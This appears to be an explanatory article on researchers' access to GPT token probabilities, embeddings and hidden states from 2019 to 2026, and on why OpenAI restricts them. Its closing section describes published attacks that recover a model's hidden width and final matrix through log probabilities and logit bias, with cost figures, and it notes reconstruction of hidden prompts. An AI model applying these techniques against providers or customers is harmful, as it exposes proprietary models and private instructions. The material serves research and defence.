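# Token-probability access to GPT models and its limits for interpretability research

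## What token probabilities and hidden states are, and how researchers use them

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of every word or piece of a word that could come next. GPT, the series of language models that OpenAI has developed since 2018, uses these probabilities to write its answers one piece at a time. Most users see only the finished text. Linguists, psychologists and interpretability researchers (who study what a model has learned and how it computes its output) often want the probabilities, or the much longer lists of numbers that the model computes to get them.

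Anyone can read both token probabilities and hidden states from a model running on their own computer, such as GPT-2, whose parameters OpenAI published in 2019. The later, closed GPT models run on OpenAI's servers. Researchers send them text through an API, an interface for outside programs, and see only what it returns. The API has returned fewer probabilities for newer models, and it has never returned the hidden states of a closed GPT model.

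### From text to probabilities

A GPT model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model stores for that vocabulary entry. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on that vector alone.

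A hidden state, also called an activation, is the vector at a given position after a given layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so for a ten-token sentence it produces 120 hidden states, each 768 numbers long.

To predict the next token, the model takes the hidden state from the last layer at the last position and multiplies it by a large matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. Out comes one raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

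pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so a full set of log probabilities holds the same information as the logits, apart from that constant.

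### Scoring a whole sentence

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed from the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead. This is the chain rule in its logarithmic form:

log P(t₁, …, tₙ) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The calculation requires little compute because a GPT model makes a prediction at every position of its input at once. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The researcher runs the model once over the text, takes the distribution at each position, finds the log probability of the token that actually comes next, and adds these log probabilities up. The model only assigns probabilities to text the researcher chose, without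 generating any. When an API offers this calculation for text the researcher supplies, it is called prompt scoring.

For single words, psycholinguists prefer a quantity called surprisal:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with probability 0.01 has about 6.6 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. According to surprisal theory, the effort a person needs to process a word is proportional to its surprisal. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) reports that surprisal values from neural language models have significantly predicted a broad range of measures of human processing difficulty.

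GPT models assign probabilities to tokens, which may be only parts of words, as when a tokenizer splits "probability" into "prob" and "ability". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) shows that multiplying a word's token probabilities does not give exactly the right probability for the word. GPT tokenizers mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the product for "key" also includes the probability of longer words such as "keyboard". Researchers can correct this by multiplying the product by the probability that a new word starts right after the word, and dividing by the probability that a new word starts at the point where this word begins. Many published studies had skipped this step. When Pimentel and Meister reran two earlier analyses with the correction, the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions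 held. Each of the two extra probabilities is a sum over every word-initial token in the vocabulary, so the correction requires the full distribution, not just the log probabilities of the tokens in the text.

### Minimal pairs and zero-shot scoring

Researchers who use sentence probabilities to study a model's knowledge of grammar usually compare two sentences that differ in one feature, called a minimal pair. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", after which English requires "are". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that had only learned to match the verb to the closest noun would favour "is".

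Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" a probability of 0.06. These numbers, like all those in the table, are invented for illustration. The surprisals are then 1.7 and 4.1 bits. Over the full sentences, in natural logarithms, the sums might look like this:

| Part of the sentence | Version with "are" | Version with "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −22.00 | −22.00 |
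| are / is | −1.20 | −2.81 |
| on the table | −3.50 | −3.60 |
| Sum | −26.70 | −28.41 |

Both versions open with the same words, so the log probabilities of those words cancel out. The grammatical sentence's total is higher by 1.71, which makes it about five and a half times as probable, so the model passes this item.

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, call such tests "zero-shot linguistic probes", which they define as sentences or phrases that show whether a model has learned a particular linguistic skill, without any training or fine-tuning on that skill. More generally, zero-shot scoring means comparing the probabilities of given texts with no training and no examples. For each of 96 test sets from three public benchmarks, Evanson and colleagues calculated the percentage of pairs in which the grammatical sentence got the higher probability. Guessing would score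 50%. They ran all 96 sets every 100 training steps on 48 GPT-2 models they trained from scratch, to compare the order in which the models and 54 children acquired grammatical skills.

The same arithmetic works for multiple-choice questions. The researcher computes the log probability of each answer given the question and treats the answer with the highest value as the model's choice. This puts long answers at a disadvantage because each extra token adds a negative number to the sum. Biderman and colleagues list several corrections, including dividing the sum by the answer's length in tokens or bytes and subtracting the answer's log probability without the question.

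Some linguists reject the use of minimal pairs altogether. Leivada and colleagues have argued that people can judge a sentence without a second one to compare it with, so a model that needs the comparison already differs from people. If probability reflected grammar, they say, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, reply with a simple model of where sentences come from. A speaker has a message m and puts it into words either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0), which gives a sentence s the probability

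P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

summed over all messages and both values of g. A sentence can therefore be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because hardly anyone would want to say it. GPT-2 gives the correct "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth mostly talk about one moon. No threshold could sort such cases. Within a well-matched pair, however, the message is nearly the same on both sides and drops out of the comparison. Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account, including the poor separation of unpaired sentences, and confirmed them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

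That is a good reason to use the paired test, but it also means that the probability of one sentence alone is weak evidence of whether the sentence is grammatical. A researcher needs the probabilities of both sentences in the pair, measured the same way.

### Two meanings of "probing"

Evanson and colleagues use "probe" to mean a set of test sentences, on which they compare a model's output probabilities. In much of the interpretability literature, a probe is instead a small classifier that researchers fit to a model's hidden states. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reserves the term "probing studies" for work with such classifiers and counts comparisons of predictions as behavioural experiments, because behaviour alone generally does not support strong conclusions about how a model represents information internally.

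*Probing Classifiers* (2021) formally describes how to train a probe. For a model f, f_l(x) is the internal representation of an input x at layer l. Researchers collect inputs whose property z is known, such as whether the subject is plural. They then train a classifier g to predict z from f_l(x) and measure how well it does.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used both token probabilities and hidden states from the same models in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences from two text collections and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens. They ran the originals and the damaged copies through six open-weight base models (models with downloadable parameters that have learned only to predict text) and recorded the hidden states at the last token of each sentence. They then trained a logistic classifier on these hidden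 states to distinguish intact sentences from damaged ones, and compared its scores with the models' log probabilities on grammar benchmarks not used to train the classifier. The two scores correlated only weakly, so neither method can simply replace the other.

Zero-shot scoring requires the log probability of every token in sentences that the researcher wrote, while a trained probe requires hidden states from the layers of interest for thousands of sentences. When a provider withdraws token probabilities, researchers can no longer use zero-shot scoring on that model. For OpenAI's closed GPT models, this doesn't change what researchers can do with trained probes, which were already impossible because OpenAI has never provided the hidden states.

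### Text embeddings are a different thing

OpenAI's API returns text embeddings, which come from separate models but can be mistaken for the hidden states of GPT models. An embedding is a single vector for a whole text, and the distance between two embeddings measures how related the texts are. OpenAI's guide recommends them for uses such as search and clustering. Embeddings from one of these models, text-embedding-3-small, are 1,536 numbers long by default.

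The confusion between text embeddings and hidden states has some basis in how OpenAI made its early embedding models. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes models that started from the parameters of GPT models and were trained further on pairs of neighbouring passages from the internet. The training rewarded similar vectors for true neighbours and dissimilar ones for passages from different pairs. The embedding was the last-layer hidden state at a special end marker. Such an embedding is therefore a hidden state, but of a different model trained for a different task. It also covers only one layer and one position, whereas a text-generating GPT model spreads its information about the input over many hidden states. The paper reports strong results from linear classifiers trained on the embeddings for tasks such as sentiment classification,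 but these classifiers show what the embedding model has retained about a text and aren't evidence about the GPT model that writes the answers.

### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model into three depths. Black-box access means sending input and reading output. Grey-box access adds limited views of the inside, and white-box access is full access to the model's internals, with the ability to change them. The scheme suits safety evaluations, but it puts log probabilities, logits and hidden states together in the grey box, and for the research described here the differences among those three decide which study is possible. A finer ladder looks like this:

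| Level | What the researcher receives | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The generated text | Asking for judgments in words; counting answers over many samples |
| Top-k list for generated tokens | The log probability of each token the model wrote, with the k most probable tokens at that position | Measuring how strongly the model favoured its own answer |
| Prompt scoring | The log probability of every token in supplied text | Zero-shot scoring; token surprisal |
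| Full logits | A score for every vocabulary entry at every position | Exact word probabilities; comparing any set of next tokens |
| Hidden states | The vectors at each layer and position | Trained probes |
| Weights | The model's parameters | All of the above, plus changing hidden states and retraining |

The order runs from least to most revealing, but a provider could offer a later level of access without an earlier one. For example, it could release hidden states but not the final matrix, which users would need to compute probabilities from them. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can offer deep access through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers.

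Top-k lists and prompt scoring both provide log probabilities, but only prompt scoring provides them for the text a researcher submits. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for programmers, describes a top-k list that gives the log probability of each output token, plus up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. If a researcher sends in "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", the API returns log probabilities for the reply but none for the sentence.

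One workaround is to send only "The keys to the cabinet", request one more token and look for "is" in the list. If "is" ranks among the top five, this works for that position. Otherwise, the researcher learns only that its probability is no higher than the fifth entry's. If the fifth entry is at 0.04, the true value could be 0.039 or 0.0001, and one missing term leaves the sum for the whole sentence unknown. This problem is common with minimal pairs, because the ungrammatical sentence contains an improbable token by design. According to OpenAI's API reference, the API also returns the log probability of the token the model picked, even when that token is not in the list, but the researcher does not choose that token.

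Chat models add a further difficulty because they treat incoming text as a message to answer. In the same tutorial, OpenAI asked the chat model gpt-4o-mini to act as an autocomplete tool and gave it the fragment "My least favorite". The most probable next token was "My", at 94.85%, which suggests the model was about to restart the sentence. "Food" had 1.74%. That figure is the probability that a reply to an instruction opens with "food", whereas a surprisal study needs the probability that "food" follows "My least favorite" in ordinary English.

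## How access to GPT token probabilities and embeddings changed, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI went from publishing a whole language model to running models that return only text. It released its March 2023 chat models without log probabilities. It restored them for generated tokens that December, left them out of its first reasoning models in 2024, and restored them again in late 2025 for users who switch the reasoning off. OpenAI has not offered prompt scoring on any GPT model released since September 2023.

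### GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first held back the larger versions, citing the risk of misuse. It published the model in four steps, ending in November 2019 with the full 1.5-billion-parameter version. OpenAI cannot take the published files back, which is partly why GPT-2 still appears in work as recent as the 2025 study of grammaticality by Hu, Wilcox and colleagues.

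In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing its parameters. The Completions interface took a text and continued it. Users could request the k most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities, and could turn on the "echo" setting to make the API repeat their own text before the continuation. Using both settings, they could see the probabilities the model assigned to tokens in their own text, which is called prompt scoring.

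A researcher could compare the scores of "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" and the same sentence with "are" by sending each in a separate request. The request turned echo on, asked for log probabilities and set the length of the continuation to zero, so that the model generated no new text. The API returned the sentence's tokens, each with its log probability given the tokens before it, except the first, which had no value because nothing preceded it. The sum of these log probabilities was the sentence's score.

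Scoring sentences with GPT-3 was cheap. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of the models the company retires, the largest GPT-3 model (davinci) cost $20 per million tokens in its last months. BLiMP, a widely used benchmark of English grammar, has 67,000 minimal pairs. At roughly ten tokens per sentence, the pairs total 1.34 million tokens, so scoring all of them on davinci would have cost about $27.

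The API at one time returned up to 100 of the most likely tokens per position, and later no more than 5. This did not affect sentence scores, because with echo on, the API gave the log probability of each token in the text, whatever its rank. But anyone comparing many possible next words after the same opening now had to send a separate request for each word outside the top five.

OpenAI added stronger models to the same interface in 2022. Two of them, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, followed instructions, while code-davinci-002 was a base model trained on both code and ordinary text. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down code-davinci-002 three days later. The model appears again among those OpenAI shut down in January 2024, so some users evidently kept access in between.

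### The chat models of 2023

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo to developers on 1 March 2023 and GPT-4 two weeks later. Both ran on a new interface, Chat Completions, which takes a list of messages instead of the single text that Completions took. Chat Completions had no echo setting and returned no log probabilities, so researchers who had scored sentences with text-davinci-003 could not do the same with GPT-4.

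On 6 July 2023, OpenAI announced in a single post that GPT-4 was generally available and that it would retire the GPT-3 models. It said it was working to close gaps in the chat interface, including the lack of log probabilities. However, it promised log probabilities only for tokens the model generates, not for tokens in the prompt.

OpenAI named a replacement for each model it was retiring. It directed users of the old base models to babbage-002 and davinci-002, released in August 2023, and users of the six instruction-following models, including text-davinci-003, to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in September. In October 2023, OpenAI changed the API to refuse requests to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that combined echo with log probabilities. Users could therefore score prompts with that model for only a few weeks, and they lost this ability about three months before text-davinci-003 shut down.

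OpenAI added log probabilities for generated tokens to Chat Completions in December 2023. Users could see up to 5 of the most probable tokens at each position, and later up to 20. When the model picks a token from below the top 20, the API returns −9999 instead of the token's log probability. A developer complains about this masking in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The masking seldom matters for ordinary output, since sampled tokens mostly come from near the top of the list, but it hides the exact values of rare tokens.

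OpenAI released another interface, the Responses API, in March 2025, and developers had to work out again how to get log probabilities. A forum thread titled *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* contains a working request for the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4.1 nano. The user has to explicitly ask for log probabilities to be included in the response, and specifying only the number of tokens to list is not enough.

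After OpenAI shut down the GPT-3 models in January 2024, their replacements, babbage-002 and davinci-002, were the only GPT models on its public API that could still score text supplied by the user. The evaluation software that Biderman and colleagues describe accepted no other OpenAI models for this task. Prompt scoring therefore remained available for almost three years, but only on models far behind the main ones OpenAI was selling.

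### Reasoning models, 2024 to mid-2026

OpenAI's reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer. Customers pay for this text, but the API does not return it, according to OpenAI's guide to these models. The first of these models, o1-preview, came out in September 2024 without log probabilities, and o1 and o3 did not provide them either.

OpenAI extended the restriction to its main GPT line with GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, requests for log probabilities from gpt-5, gpt-5-mini or gpt-5-nano raise an error. Developers on the forum quote the error message as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". That cannot be the full explanation if, as a developer reports in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, gpt-5-chat, a variant that did not reason, also returned no log probabilities.

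GPT-5.1 partly reversed this in November 2025. Newer reasoning models have a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate text they write before answering. At its lowest value, "none", the model answers directly. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return log probabilities at this value and an error at any other. The condition makes technical sense because, with reasoning on, the probability of an answer token would depend on the prompt, the answer so far, and a long text that the researcher cannot see and that differs from run to run.

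OpenAI made little of the return, and the feature did not work reliably. In the spring of 2026, developers compared notes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another forum thread. One of them sent the same series of requests to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex (a programming model) and GPT-5.4, with these results:

| Request | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the chosen token only | Worked | Worked |
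| The single most probable token at each position | Worked | Worked |
| Two or more of the most probable tokens | Worked up to 5 | Server error |

Another developer later got a list of 20 tokens from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The errors look like faults rather than a policy, because they were generic server errors and the same developer points out that the API has a specific message for users who may not request log probabilities from a model. A researcher who can get only one token per position cannot compare "is" with "are", so these models were of little use for that kind of work while the fault lasted.

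For classification, many developers use structured outputs, a feature that forces the model to answer in a fixed format, such as one label from a list. They would like to use the label's probability as a measure of confidence. The developer who opened the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got log probabilities from both models for free text, but the API returned an empty list when structured outputs were switched on.

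Log probabilities should be available for GPT-5.5 when effort is set to "none", but the evidence is indirect. The model accepts that value, and according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* it has every API feature that GPT-5.4 had, though the guide never mentions log probabilities. Effort defaulted to "none" for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, but it defaults to "medium" for GPT-5.5, so older code that relied on the default would need to set "none" explicitly.

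It is unclear whether GPT-5.6, from July 2026, returns log probabilities. It too accepts "none", but OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* does not state whether the model returns them, and OpenAI's general reference, *Create chat completion*, warns only that support for a setting can differ between models. GPT-5.6 probably does return them at "none", since GPT-5.4 did and some GPT-6 models appear to. A single test request would settle the question, and after the trouble with GPT-5.2, such a test is sensible with any of these models.

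### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its most capable model. That day's entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that Astra does not support log probabilities. Astra also rejects the effort value "none", so the workaround from the GPT-5 series no longer works, and it does not let users change temperature or top-p, two settings that control how randomly a model picks its tokens. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the old Completions interface as unsupported, so the old method of scoring prompts is unavailable too.

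The smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out on 22 September under less strict terms, as they accept a reasoning effort of "none". In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log probability settings from their requests at any other effort. This suggests that the settings work at "none", but OpenAI does not confirm it directly, though it did for GPT-5.2.

A week later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which does not accept "none", the value that log probabilities require. Developers who switch from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol therefore lose access to log probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast model released on 26 October, accepts "none" again.

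The GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, followed on 17 November. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the settings for log probabilities, top-k lists, temperature and top-p, and to replace "none" with "low". The API rejects requests to either model that contain "none".

OpenAI released seven general-purpose GPT-6 models in eleven weeks. Three (GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra) appear to return log probabilities with reasoning off. The other four do not, including both models that OpenAI recommends for its customers' hardest work. Log probabilities are therefore of little use for studying what the strongest GPT models have learned.

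### Retirements

Once OpenAI shuts down a closed model, nobody can rerun a study that used it. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002 on 28 September 2026. By November 2026 OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with a closure on schedule.

That removed the last publicly documented way to score a supplied text on a GPT model hosted by OpenAI. Some customers may have kept access for a short time afterwards, because versions of babbage-002 and davinci-002 that they had fine-tuned on their own data had a later shutdown date of 23 October 2026. OpenAI's shutdown list for that day also includes entries such as "gpt-4-completions", a name that suggests some customers could use GPT-4 through the older interface. OpenAI does not say there what those versions returned.

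OpenAI suggested gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini as replacements for davinci-002. Either may suit a business that wants generated text, but neither can replace davinci-002 for zero-shot scoring because neither returns log probabilities for the tokens in a prompt, and gpt-5-mini does not return them even for its own output.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o1 also had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on 11 December. On 14 January 2027 OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. This matters more for research that uses probabilities, because these models return up to 20 log probabilities per position and do not reason, so researchers have no effort setting to account for. OpenAI announced this on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its policy on the same page is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models.

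The suggested replacement for all four is GPT-6 Luna. Developers who use log probabilities as a rough confidence score can probably keep doing so with Luna at effort "none", but researchers cannot use it to extend a series of GPT-4o measurements because it is a different model. From mid-January, every log probability that OpenAI's main GPT models return will come from a reasoning model with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1, the first model to offer log probabilities this way, is due to shut down on 1 April 2027.

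OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. They have to arrange this with its sales team.

### Embeddings and hidden states

OpenAI shut down its first embedding models at the same time as GPT-3. The sixteen models came in four sizes, named after the GPT-3 models, and were for comparing texts, searching texts and searching code. Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues described these GPT-based models. The davinci versions returned vectors of 12,288 numbers, the same width as the hidden states in the largest GPT-3, and cost $200 per million tokens, ten times the price of davinci.

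OpenAI announced on 6 July 2023 that it would shut down its sixteen old embedding models on 4 January 2024. It now recommends text-embedding-3-small as the replacement for all of them, but that model's vectors are not compatible with the old ones. Anyone who had fitted a classifier to the old embeddings had to compute new ones for every text and refit the classifier, and results obtained with the old models can no longer be reproduced.

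OpenAI continued to offer embeddings after the retirement but replaced the models behind them. The retirement did not change researchers' access to hidden states, because OpenAI has not offered those of any closed GPT model on its public API, in 2020 or since.

### Access by model

Other large providers offer no more access than OpenAI. Anthropic's Messages API has no setting for log probabilities. Google's Gemini API can return them for generated tokens, with a list of the top candidates, but support varies by model. Neither company offers log probabilities for the tokens in a prompt.

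In the table below, "effort none" means that log probabilities are available only with reasoning switched off. "Implied" means that OpenAI's documentation suggests support without stating it. Shutdown dates are those OpenAI announced. Where a row covers several versions of a model, it gives the date for the last one.

| Model | Released | Shutdown | Prompt scoring | Top-k list for generated tokens | Hidden states |
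|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb–Nov 2019 | Weights are public | Yes | Whole vocabulary | Yes |
| GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie, davinci) | Jun 2020 | 4 Jan 2024 | Yes | Up to 100, later 5 | No |
| text-davinci-002 and -003 | 2022 | 4 Jan 2024 | Yes | Up to 5 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 23 Oct 2026 | No | None until Dec 2023; then up to 5, later 20 | No |
| babbage-002, davinci-002 | Aug 2023 | 28 Sep 2026 | Yes | Up to 5 | No |
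| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sep 2023 | 28 Sep 2026 | Until Oct 2023 | Up to 5 | No |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | No | Up to 20 | No |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 23 Oct 2026 | No | No | No |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | No | Up to 20 | No |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | No | No | No |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2027 | No | Effort none; up to 5 in developers' tests | No |
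| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | Not announced | No | Effort none; errors above 1 in developers' tests | No |
| GPT-5.4 | By Mar 2026 | Not announced | No | Effort none; errors above 1 at first, later 20 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | By Jun 2026 | Not announced | No | Effort none (implied) | No |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 Jul 2026 | Not announced | No | Not documented; probably effort none | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | Not announced | No | No | No |
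| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 Sep 2026 | Not announced | No | Effort none (implied) | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 Sep 2026 | Not announced | No | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 Oct 2026 | Not announced | No | Effort none (implied) | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 Nov 2026 | Not announced | No | No | No |

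## Why OpenAI restricts token probabilities

OpenAI does not seem to have explained publicly why it ended prompt scoring, though it has given reasons for keeping the design of its models secret and for hiding the text that its reasoning models write before they answer. Researchers and developers have guessed that log probabilities may leak parts of the model, help competitors copy it, or make little sense for a model that reasons first. All of these are plausible, but the first restrictions came before anyone had published the best-known attack, and OpenAI dealt with that attack without removing log probabilities.

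### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes the report's two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". The paper explains the first by the high cost of training such models, and the second by noting that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. Both reasons concern architecture and training, so they justify withholding log probabilities only if log probabilities reveal something about the architecture or help a competitor train a model.

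In July 2023 OpenAI described the lack of log probabilities in its Chat Completions interface as one of the "last few remaining gaps". It gave commercial and technical reasons for moving everyone to that interface. Chat Completions already accounted for 97% of GPT use on the API, structured prompts often gave better results, and retiring old models would free computing capacity. Separating a developer's instructions from a user's text also lowered the risk of prompt injection, in which the user's text contains its own instructions to the model. Researchers' prompt scoring was part of the remaining 3%, and OpenAI had no plans to publicly release new models on the interface they used.

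In the forum thread *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints*, developers kept asking when the feature would arrive and were promised in several replies that it would. One developer asked whether the plan included log probabilities for prompts, and warned that losing them would speed up a move to open-source models. The next reply was an announcement that log probabilities were available in Chat Completions, with no answer about prompts.

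In October 2023, OpenAI blocked prompt scoring with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a use that had already worked. The API refused only requests that combined echo with log probabilities, so OpenAI must have blocked that use deliberately. There seems to be no official explanation.

OpenAI was more open about why it hid the reasoning text of o1, its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning among the reasons. OpenAI argued that the text is useful for monitoring only if the model is not trained to make it presentable, and that without such training the text may contain things OpenAI does not want to show users. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and offered a summary of the reasoning instead.

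These reasons apply to the log probabilities of the reasoning tokens, because a list of log probabilities includes the tokens themselves and would reveal the hidden text. It is less obvious that they apply to the log probabilities of the answer, which the user can read anyway. For the GPT-6 models, OpenAI tells developers which settings to remove from their requests but does not explain why.

### Leakage of model parameters

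Log probabilities do leak information about a model, because of a simple fact about matrices. If x is the last hidden state, a vector of h numbers (h is the model's width), and W is the final matrix, then the logits are

z = W·x

The width is usually a few thousand, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries. The model computes all 100,000 logits from only a few thousand free numbers, which leaves a pattern in the logits.

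For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, a and b, which its matrix turns into the logits (a, b, a + b, a − b). For any input, the third logit is the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference. An outsider who collects enough sets of logits will notice that the first two always determine the other two, and can conclude that the hidden state has a width of two without ever seeing it.

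For a real model, an outsider puts n logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. If the columns of H are the corresponding hidden states, then

Q = W·H

The rank of Q, which is the number of its linearly independent columns, cannot exceed the width h. As the outsider adds outputs, the rank rises until it reaches h.

Rounding errors complicate this a little because they make every new vector slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of Q, which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction, and looked for the point where these values suddenly become tiny. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The estimate was off by at most one for five of six open-weight models. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, the estimate was 757 instead of the full width of 768 because the model effectively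 uses only 757 of its dimensions.

APIs return log probabilities instead of logits, but this does little to protect the provider because the two differ only by a constant at each position. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) remove the constant in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* by subtracting the average log probability over the whole vocabulary. The resulting vectors still span at most h dimensions, where h is the model's hidden size.

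The same data also reveal W itself, up to a point. For any invertible matrix G with h rows and h columns,

Q = W·H = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·H)

so the outputs look exactly the same whether the final matrix is W or W·G. An outsider can recover W·G but cannot tell which G is involved.

All this requires complete logit vectors, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned them. They reconstructed the vectors using logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen amount to a token's logit before the softmax. Developers use it to ban or encourage particular words, but it can also move an improbable token into the top-k list, for which the API returns log probabilities. The researcher can then correct for the known bias.

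With OpenAI's permission, the team tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

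The team extracted the matrices of ada and babbage for less than $20 in total and later deleted the data. It only estimated the cost of extracting the other three models' matrices, to keep the weights secure. The paper's headline figure of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo matches its estimate for the instruct version, and its estimate for the chat version is four times as high. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models.

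Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same weakness independently, did publish an estimate. They collected almost 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. Faulty outputs can only add dimensions, so the researchers took this as an upper limit. They guessed that the true width was 4,096 because widths are traditionally powers of two. The guess is less trustworthy than the limit, since the widths of babbage-002 and the largest GPT-3 (12,288) are not powers of two. If the guess is right, gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, as most known models of that width do, although it could have had many more in total.

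Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last layer, and no obvious way to use it to learn the layers beneath. They were more worried about what later attacks might achieve. Finlayson and colleagues went further and argued that providers did not need to change their APIs at all. They reasoned that knowing a model's width does not let a competitor rebuild the model or improve its own, and that it gives customers a way to check what they are paying for.

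The check works because the space that a model's outputs span depends on W, so it can serve as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open-weight model, and found that it fitted that checkpoint's space but not the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after. A customer who sees the logits change while the space stays the same can infer that the provider has changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. An auditor could also catch a company that sells access to someone else's open-weight model in breach of its licence.

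Log probabilities can expose customers' secrets as well as the provider's. Morris and colleagues (2023), cited by Finlayson and colleagues, used a model's output probabilities to reconstruct prompts hidden from the user. Many businesses put their own instructions in such prompts, so a provider has some reason to protect them.

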